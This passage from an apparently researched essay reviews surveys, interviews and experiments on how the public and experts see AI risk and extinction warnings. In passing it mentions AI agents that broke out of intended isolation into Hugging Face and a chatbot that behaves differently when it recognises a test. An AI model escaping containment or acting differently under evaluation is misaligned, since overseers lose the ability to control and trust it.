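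Li and colleagues studied chatbots in general, but the same ways of reasoning appear in the answers about extinction. The person who complained about Siri was reasoning from experience. Another called AI "a programmable machine", comparing it to a familiar object. A third thought that AI systems "are taught to learn" and constantly grow in knowledge. That is an understandable reading of "machine learning", but a language model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training. This person didn't expect AI to take over, but someone else with the same belief about how AI works could easily find it terrifying.

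The belief that people program everything AI does is more clearly connected to danger. Training can give a model goals that nobody programmed, so misalignment is not always an ordinary bug that programmers can find and fix.

One respondent made a better argument that companies can control AI, pointing out that they had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. The filters are evidence of some control, but not of the exact control the respondent inferred. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

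These answers can't show whether believing that programmers control AI makes people less afraid. Rethink Priorities did not categorize the explanations of people who agreed with the statement, and some of them may also believe this but not trust the programmers.

### Why Americans call the risks high

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. In an open-ended question, it asked 1,515 of the people who gave those ratings for their main reason. The table lists the most relevant codes for their answers, with my own guess at the nearest story or expert threat model for each.

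| Reason | Share of the 1,515 | Nearest story or threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Makes us dependent, lazy or less able to think | 22% | None |
| Hard to tell what is real | 11% | Misuse, in part |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11% | Misuse |
| AI taking over | 9% | Replacement; misalignment |
| Job loss | 9% | Replacement; gradual disempowerment |
| No control over AI | 8% | Loss of control, or weak regulation |
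| Inequality | 2% | Greed; concentration of power |
| Don't trust technology companies | 2% | Greed |
| Makes us less human | 3% | Merger, perhaps |

Few of these answers seem to describe a catastrophe. Pew had no code for extinction, and the closest codes, "AI taking over" and "no control over AI", together make up 17% of answers. Even if all of those answers described a catastrophe, they would represent only about 10% of all adults (17% of the 57% who were asked). "AI taking over" alone represents about 5% of all adults. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Pew didn't ask people who rated the risks as medium or low, and some answers about bad purposes may have been about weapons.

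It could also be lower, because "taking over" is ambiguous. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) quotes a schoolteacher who listed curiosity, critical thinking and creativity as traits that AI is "slowly taking over from us". She meant that children would stop developing these traits, and Pew used her answer to illustrate the erosion of human abilities. A shorter answer with the same words might have been classified as AI takeover.

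Pew asked about society as a whole and asked only for the main reason. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would presumably mention that before job losses, so the low figure is fairly good evidence that few people were thinking primarily of extinction. It is also consistent with the 9% of British adults who named AI when asked, without prompts, to list likely causes of extinction. The AI experts quoted in Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* also brought up nearer harms, including those to do with privacy and misinformation, when interviewers asked what concerned them.

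People are much more likely to report a worry when a survey lists it than when they answer an open question. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) had YouGov show 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms from AI, and 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss. When Pew asked an open question, 9% of those who rated the risks as high gave job loss as a reason. Both figures can be right, because people may worry about many things and write down only one.

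Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a "notable share" of the open answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew, but she didn't give a number. She suggested that films had prepared people to fear AI long before chatbots existed, and said she couldn't remember a film about a sinister smartphone. Answers that name a film are also hard to code, because the respondent may believe the film's whole account of who causes the harm, how it happens and how it ends, or may just be using the title as shorthand for "dangerous".

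### One answer on the grid

In an answer published by Pew, a man in his sixties said, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He thought the technology would advance faster than people could anticipate its effects, good or bad, and that this would make it extremely difficult to introduce policies and laws to soften the upheaval it could cause for everyone.

| Part | His answer |
|---|---|
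| Actor | Society, which acts too slowly; nobody who does the harm |
| Motive or goal | None given |
| Capability | Rapid progress, but he doesn't say at what |
| Steps | AI advances, people fail to anticipate its effects, rules come too late, then a gap |
| Outcome | "Upheaval" for every member of society |
| Remedy | Regulation and risk management, though he doubts they will come in time |

He explains why nobody will prevent the harm but doesn't say what the harm is, so his account is compatible with any of the five expert threat models. The upheaval could be an epidemic, mass unemployment or a coup, and slow regulation would make each of them worse. Safahi's novel, by contrast, describes the harm in detail but doesn't explain its origin.

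The man may well have had a particular harm in mind without describing it, since Pew asked why he rated the risk as high, not how events would unfold.

### Interviews with 80,000 chatbot users

An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions of far more people than a human could. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude during one week in December 2025. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked set questions, followed up on the answers, and later sorted the interviews into categories.

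People raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%), which included AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. Misuse came up in 13.0% of interviews. Existential risk, a category that also covered uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned AI, came last of the 13 main concerns. About 5,400 of the 80,508 people interviewed (6.7%) raised concerns in this category. One of them, an American software engineer, said "nobody gets to grow up" if developers build superintelligence without solving alignment.

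The sample wasn't random, so the margin of error for a random sample of its size, about a third of a percentage point, doesn't apply. All the participants used Claude and were willing to be interviewed by it, so people who avoid AI because they fear it are missing. The participants were also talking to the product of a company that might publish what they said.

The order of the questions probably mattered too. Claude first asked people what they hoped AI would do for them, then whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values. Someone who had just described getting home earlier to see the children might next think of a chatbot that wastes time with wrong answers. Anthropic acknowledges that interviewing its own users and asking the questions in this order may both have made the interviews more positive.

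Worries differed by region. Only 8% of North American users had no concerns, compared with 18% in sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in South Asia. Users in East Asia worried less than those elsewhere about surveillance (7%) and more about losing the ability to think for themselves (18%). Users in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America talked more about jobs and unreliable answers than about abstract dangers such as existential risk. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries may have more immediate economic pressures and may have seen less of AI at work. Its users there may also be unusually keen on new technology. The global averages mostly reflect richer countries, since nearly half of the interviews came from North America and Western Europe.

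The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tries to avoid relying on one company's customers. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people across 70 countries, in samples meant to represent the world. One round, on AI agents, had 1,000 participants from about 70 countries, or roughly 14 per country on average. That may be enough to describe global opinion in broad terms, but not to compare individual countries.

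The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants liked the convenience of agents but did not want to give up control to get it. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held its builders more accountable than users or regulators.

The project also collects open answers and counts how many participants agree with each one, so it can measure support without a researcher having to categorize the answers. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, reports answers about times when an AI seemed to understand people. Thirty-nine participants agreed with the answer "When he says he understands human feelings". People who believe a chatbot when it says this can't be very reassured by the idea that AI is harmless because it has no emotions.

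### Greed, replacement and merger in open answers

People mention greed in these answers much less often than they express distrust of AI companies in polls. In Anthropic's YouGov survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. Just 2% of Pew's respondents gave distrust of technology companies as a reason for rating the risks as high. People may take corporate greed for granted and, when asked about risk, describe what they expect to happen instead.

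The coding could also hide concerns about greed. An American technical support specialist told Anthropic's interviewer about losing a job "because my company wanted to replace me with an AI system". A coder would naturally file this under jobs, though it describes a company harming a worker. The quote doesn't show whether the company was greedy or struggling to survive. Most participants in the Global Dialogues held AI's builders accountable, but that doesn't mean they thought the builders were greedy, since people would blame the engineers of a collapsed bridge even if the engineers had meant well.

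The replacement story is more common, and people mostly tell it about work. An unemployed American compared people today to the horses that cars replaced. The comparison fits gradual disempowerment better than an uprising, because replacing horses involved no hostility.

But the most common reason in Pew's survey was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less able to think. This differs from the usual story of replacement by better machines because people's own abilities decline. None of the five expert threat models starts with such a decline, but it could make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse, because people who hand a job to AI and forget how to do it will struggle to take it back.

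Hardly anyone describes a merger with machines. The 3% in Pew's "less human" category might include a few people who fear brain implants, but the category is vague enough to include people who think we are all becoming lazy. The closest example in Anthropic's published answers comes from a student in Japan, who felt that Claude, not the student, was drawing the line between them, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

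## Studies that compare experts with the public

Open answers show what worries the public, but finding out whether AI experts share those worries requires comparing the two groups, ideally with the same questions. Several teams have done this since 2024. The experts in these studies expect far more good from AI than the public does. The two groups' views on harms are closer, though the results depend heavily on which experts the researchers choose.

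### Similar worries, different hopes

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. Pew surveyed the adults from 12 to 18 August 2024, using a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. It surveyed the experts from 14 August to 31 October, drawing them from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Nobody has reliable figures on who works in the field as a whole, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, which represent only the experts who replied.

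| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
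| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts were less worried about jobs overall, but about three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, against 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota driver who feared driverless trucks, was therefore closer to the experts than to most other Americans. The two groups probably differed on truck drivers because they disagreed about how well AI would drive. In the same Pew Research Center surveys, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought AI would do a better job than people who drive for a living.

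O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a similar pattern from a much larger group of experts. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses received between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Some of their questions came from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Their sample was global, but researchers based in Britain did not answer very differently from the rest.

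Less than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet when the two groups chose possible harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

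The response rate was 7.6%, and researchers who answer a survey about AI's effects on society may think about those effects more than their colleagues do. This could make researchers look more like the public than they are.

### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues studied how people combine risks and benefits into an overall opinion. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. After removing careless answers, they had 1,100 Germans (their abstract says 1,110) and 119 academic experts, most of whom also lived in Germany. Each person rated 15 random scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted these ratings to scales from −100 to +100.

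On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 versus 13), less risky (19 versus 35) and more useful (15 versus −5). The average value rating was negative for both groups, at −4 for experts and −20 for the public.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. They predicted each person's average value rating from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit:

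public: value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

For a member of the public who rates risk ten points higher than another, the formula predicts a value rating 3.6 points lower. For one who rates benefit ten points higher, it predicts a value rating 7 points higher. Risk therefore has about half as much weight as benefit for the public, and about a third as much for the experts. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily.

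Those weights describe differences between people, so they can't explain why a group likes one scenario and dislikes another. For that, Brauner and colleagues ran another regression on the average ratings of the 71 scenarios. This time the two groups gave risk almost the same weight:

public: value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

experts: value = −7.0 − 0.483 × risk + 0.795 × benefit

One scenario was that AI decides on medical treatments. The public rated its risk at 45.9 and its benefit at 5.8, while the experts gave 12.8 and 55.1. The formulas predict

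public: 1.4 − 0.504 × 45.9 + 0.710 × 5.8 ≈ −18

experts: −7.0 − 0.483 × 12.8 + 0.795 × 55.1 ≈ 31.

The actual value ratings were −15 and 39, so the formulas are roughly right. But putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula gives

−7.0 − 0.483 × 45.9 + 0.795 × 5.8 ≈ −25.

If the experts had thought AI treatment as risky and useless as the public did, they would have liked it even less than the public did. So the two groups disagree about this scenario mainly because they expect different risks and benefits from AI doctors. Differences in how they weigh risk explain little of the disagreement. Evidence about how well AI chooses treatments could narrow the gap, whichever group is mistaken.

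The public also tends to see AI as either useful and safe or useless and risky. The correlation between a person's average ratings of risk and benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a similar result from a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard. Of the scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. An expert's enthusiasm for AI is therefore poor evidence that they think it is safe.

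### Experts who worry about people more than machines

Experts and the public differ on the scenarios closest to stories of AI danger. The table gives Brauner and colleagues' average ratings. A negative likelihood means that people leaned towards "will not happen" within ten years.

| Scenario | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Value, public | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 90.5 | −66.1 | −92.1 |
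| An elite influences AI | 27.8 | 52.2 | −39.7 | −43.5 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | −33.5 | 2.9 |
| AI becomes part of the human body | −13.5 | 5.6 | −21.2 | 12.5 |
| AI makes society lazy | 26.8 | −3.6 | −35.7 | −27.4 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | −24.2 | −45.8 | −50.8 |
| AI has its own consciousness | −10.7 | −51.7 | −37.1 | −22.6 |
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | −43.4 | −80.8 |

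The experts were more likely than the public to expect harm from criminals and elites, and less likely to expect it from AI acting alone. Their ratings therefore fit the greed story better than the story of a robot uprising. They also thought AI was more likely to destroy many jobs than the public did but, unlike the public, were not very concerned about it. This may be because academics expect to keep their own jobs or think a world with less work would be good.

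These averages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Each expert rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario received about 25 expert ratings (119 × 15 ÷ 71). The public's value rating for the destruction of humanity is also surprisingly mild, at −43.4. Careless answers may partly explain this, since random answers average zero and pull every rating towards the middle. They would also make the public seem to think extinction is more likely than it actually does. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity, but their figures show the opposite.

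Ratings of "risk" are also hard to interpret. The experts rated the personal risk from AI that knows everything about them at 74.4, and from AI that destroys humanity at 30.7. They presumably rated extinction lower because they considered it unlikely, since they can't have thought it less harmful.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and coded the 3,718 answers by hand, with up to three codes each. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that most researchers see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

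The 3.4% doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is possible, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in Grace and colleagues' survey, might still worry most about fake news that is already circulating. Karanam, the survey's main coder, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the coders also had a separate category for alignment and control, with 4.0% of answers. Together the two categories cover at most 7.4% of answers.

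Power concentration (3.9%), profit-driven development (3.2%) and technology companies (2.1%) add up to slightly more, at most 9.2%. One researcher's complaint that AI belongs to "people who are only interested in money and power" could also appear in an op-ed by a non-expert.

### How the choice of experts changes the gap

Pew Research Center's data show how much the choice of experts matters. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts at private companies. A sample with three university experts for every company expert would give about 55%, which is what Pew found overall. Reversing the proportions would give about 44%. The same question could therefore show experts roughly agreeing with the public or differing from it by 15 points, depending on the sample.

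Among the experts, men were also more optimistic than women, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States. The experts' overall figure of 56% implies that the sample had roughly three men for every woman. With equal numbers, the figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been 33 points instead of 39. Expertise still seems to matter, since the women among the experts were more hopeful than the men among the public (22%).

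#### Company staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. The researchers surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

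In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. If that pattern holds, Anthropic's staff should on average expect higher unemployment than the public. Pew's conference authors were less likely than the public to expect job losses, so surveying different experts may reverse the gap. Timing could also explain part of the reversal, because AI improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

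Anthropic's staff have a commercial reason to believe in their product, but they may also have seen more of what it can do. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the other adults said it cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues asked about capabilities and the economy, so they did not measure whether the staff also expect more danger.

#### Safety researchers

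None of these studies reports separate results for AI safety researchers, the experts who work most directly on catastrophe. The 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett included them but asked them to assume a catastrophe, so the evidence of how worried they are comes mostly from individual statements. One example is Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His estimate covers a single decade, so he may well be more worried than the median American in Rethink Priorities' survey, who gave about 15% for the period to 2100. One researcher's estimate can't represent the field, but a survey of safety researchers could find them more worried than the public, whereas the academics in Brauner's study were much less worried.

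#### Famous names

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) treated the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI as experts, and extracted their hopes and fears from the magazine's interviews. They then recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The participants wrote down their own hopes and fears, looked at what these experts had said, and then voted on pairs of statements taken from the experts' views, choosing which one they wished society had spent money on. The votes produced a ranking of 40 statements.

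Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while the famous figures stress regulation. Their evidence for this contrast is thin. Job loss was the most common theme in both groups, and control was not among the public's five most common themes. Control did well in the vote, where keeping AI under human oversight came third and preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth. But the public apparently wanted regulation too, since setting clear objectives and strict guardrails came fourth and avoiding a slowdown caused by strict regulation came last.

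A person can easily fear losing control of AI and also see regulation as a remedy. The *Time* journalists also tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so a political adviser would naturally talk about rules. A participant who had just rated a feeling on a scale from "no fear" to "terrified" would tend to describe something frightening.

Moreira and colleagues suggest that the figures talk about regulation to draw attention away from making money. This is a version of the second greed story, but magazine interviews can't establish a motive, and only 31 of the 100 figures came from industry.

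The most useful part of the study is a score for how far each kind of figure was from the public. It averages the positions that a group's concerns occupied in the public's ranking, where 0 is the top and 1 is the bottom, and counts a concern more often if more of the group mentioned it. Suppose three billionaires mention a statement near the top, at 0.1, and one mentions a statement near the bottom, at 0.9. Their score is

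(3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.3,

where 0.5 would mean no relationship with the public's priorities. Figures under 38, academics and people who were not billionaires came closest to the public. Older figures were furthest away, and billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley also tended to do poorly. With only 11 billionaires on the list, a few interviews could have changed their result.

### Similar worries can have different causes

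Like the polls, these studies rarely include questions about how AI would come to cause harm, so experts and lay people can give identical answers while holding quite different theories.

In Pew Research Center's surveys, 55% of experts and 55% of the public were highly concerned about bias. One expert told Pew's interviewers that it was "a misconception that there is a malicious computer scientist" who puts racism and sexism into a model. The expert said that developers collect text from the internet without understanding where it comes from, and that the bias is already in the text. Members of the public may think the same, or they may blame a malicious programmer. The percentages would be the same either way, but removing the programmer would help only if the second explanation were right.

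Experts also leave out steps when they have only a line or two to answer. Karanam found that few of the researchers who named misuse as their greatest worry gave a specific case, so it was often unclear who would harm whom, or how. A layperson who writes "bad people will use AI" may be no vaguer than a computer scientist who answers the same question with "misuse".

Interviews can reveal more about what people think causes AI danger. In a 2024 study cited by Brauner and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. People in both groups criticised AI development for being driven by profit. This supports the idea that the public and experts both see greed as a cause of danger, though a critic of profit may be thinking of unfair prices rather than extinction.

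Sacher and colleagues come closest to testing a causal step with a large sample. They found nearly the same relationship among the staff and the public between how much of their own work people expected AI to do and how much unemployment they expected. According to the Korean summary, they concluded that the two groups do not seem to have different theories of the labour market, but have had different experiences of what AI can do. This resembles the medical example, where the groups reasoned in much the same way from different expectations. The evidence is still indirect, because a generally gloomy person might predict both more automation and more unemployment without thinking that one causes the other.

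Researchers could test the greed story more directly by asking experts and the public how much safer AI would become if people with no interest in money ran every AI company. People who blame greed should expect a larger improvement than people who think developers don't know how to control what a system learns.

### Where the beliefs match

The table compares these results with the expert threat models. "Match" means experts and the public hold the belief to a similar degree or for similar reasons. "Partial match" means they agree on part of the belief but differ over likelihood, importance or cause.

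| Belief | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People will use AI for crime and deception | Match | Both groups rated criminal misuse very likely (Brauner and colleagues) and put cybercrime and disinformation in their top three harms (O'Donovan and colleagues) |
| AI could help people make biological weapons | Mismatch in priority | A leading expert scenario, but the public ranked preventing new pathogens 34th of 40 (Moreira and colleagues) |
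| A few people will gain too much power over AI | Match | Both groups expected an elite to influence AI and disliked the idea (Brauner and colleagues); the public ranked preventing centralised power 9th of 40 (Moreira and colleagues) |
| Greedy companies are the root of the danger | Partial match | Similar distrust of companies, 59% and 55% (Pew Research Center), but the expert race model works without greed |
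| Competition makes AI more dangerous | Partial match | *Driven to Extinction* makes the experts' argument, but the public ranked avoiding rivalry between democratic and authoritarian countries 39th of 40 (Moreira and colleagues) |
| AI will put people out of work | Partial match | Conference authors expected less job loss than the public (Pew Research Center); company staff expected AI to do more of their work (Sacher and colleagues) |
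| More automation means more unemployment | Match | A similar relationship in both groups (Sacher and colleagues) |
| Humans will lose control of AI | Partial match | Both groups would hate it, but only the public leaned towards expecting it within ten years (Brauner and colleagues); Field's experts were split |
| AI will destroy humanity | Partial match | Both groups leaned against it within ten years, experts much more firmly (Brauner and colleagues); individual experts' estimates run from about 0% to 99% |
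| AI will become conscious | Mismatch | Experts thought it far less likely within ten years (Brauner and colleagues), and their threat models do not need it |
| Joining humans with machines is bad | Mismatch | The public disliked the idea of AI in the human body, while experts mildly liked it (Brauner and colleagues) |
| AI will make people lazy or less able to think | Partial match | The public expected laziness and experts were unsure (Brauner and colleagues); 2.3% of researchers named loss of skills as their greatest worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) |
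| Government will regulate AI too little | Match | About 60% and 56% (Pew Research Center) |

Experts may be moving closer to the public on the loss of human abilities. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans in May 2026 were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically. Technology pioneers, policymakers and scholars had raised similar concerns in a report that April. The two groups' views match only partly so far, but a new survey of experts might show full agreement.

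The entries on greed and competition are the least certain, because they are about causes and most of the evidence is about attitudes. The verdict on biological weapons also depends on a vote about spending priorities. A participant might have found new pathogens terrifying and still preferred to spend the money on human rights, which ranked first in the vote.

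## Experiments on what changes people's beliefs about AI danger

Surveys can show that people who know more about AI danger worry more about it, but not whether learning about it made them worry. Experiments can help settle this by randomly choosing which participants read a text. The readers and non-readers should then be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if the readers end up more worried, the text is probably the reason.

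Most experiments on beliefs about AI danger take a few minutes online, which limits what they can show. Outside an experiment, people choose what they read, and they hear the same warning many times from people they trust or distrust. Participants who answer right after reading haven't had time to forget the text or argue about it with a friend. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find. And an experiment on individual readers can't show how a warning affects an editor's choice of stories or a government's budget.

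### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and longtermism, two movements closely associated with warnings about the far future, receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

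For the distraction argument to hold, talk of extinction must cause some change that draws attention or money away from present harms. Critics say, for example, that the talk fuels hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then alarmed people. They grant that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

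Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract readers from AI's present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

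The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
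| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without an adjustment, even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would on average fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05).

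Only one of the seven results on present harms went the way the critics predicted. In Study 2, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, and the result only just missed the usual threshold. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% range for the change is

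0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.18 to +0.40.

Study 3 is therefore consistent with a drop of nearly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but not with one as large as in Study 2. Whichever headlines they had read, people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The result is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss concerns about biased software. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but an agency with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to hiring software and also assign all ten to checking whether AI helps people make biological weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

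Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, has given up both versions of the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him admitting that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He says he changed his mind more than a year before the Zurich paper. He thinks that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one informed observer's reading of American politics, and nobody has tested it in an experiment.

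### The Seismic message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They found that warnings of mortal danger appeal least to the public. They are campaigners who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want public pressure for AI regulation. They also write that they themselves were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", so the finding is awkward for them and slightly more credible as a result.

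On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18, and people picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). The simplest way to score such a test is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message that people picked 1,000 times as most compelling and 650 times as least compelling would score 350 ÷ 3,500, or 0.1.

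The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Every question in this test produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk messages "ineffective", but their test shows only that people found the other messages more compelling. It did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or signed anything. The test also used only three messages per theme, which is very few. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled the mental health average down from about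 zero, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered the existential risk average in the same way.

A high score may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why the extinction message performed poorly. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows 1,024-fold in five years, but a person who assumes the same gain every six months expects it to grow only 11-fold, and will find a forecast based on doubling absurd. Finally, people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and they have no experience of superintelligence.

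They acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The explanation about death fits their results poorly, because people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots, and because weapons of mass destruction outscored extinction. Personal relevance better explains why jobs and children scored well.

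### Near harms as a route to catastrophic ones

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising people around harms they already recognise, then building on the laws that result. Anger about a suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help against catastrophic risks. They cite the precedent of environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one agenda.

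They acknowledge the main objection, which is that politicians might introduce parental controls or age limits for chatbots and the public might then lose interest. The broader measures might not automatically apply to catastrophic risks either. An auditor hired to check how a chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers would have no reason to look for signs that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Liability applies more easily, because a company could owe damages for many kinds of harm, but it would not deter someone who expects either to win the AI race or to die.

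How well the strategy works also depends on the threat model. Campaigns about jobs could lead fairly directly to policies against gradual disempowerment, which begins with AI replacing workers. They are much less relevant to biological weapons or to what a system learns in training.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

People may support regulation without expecting a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

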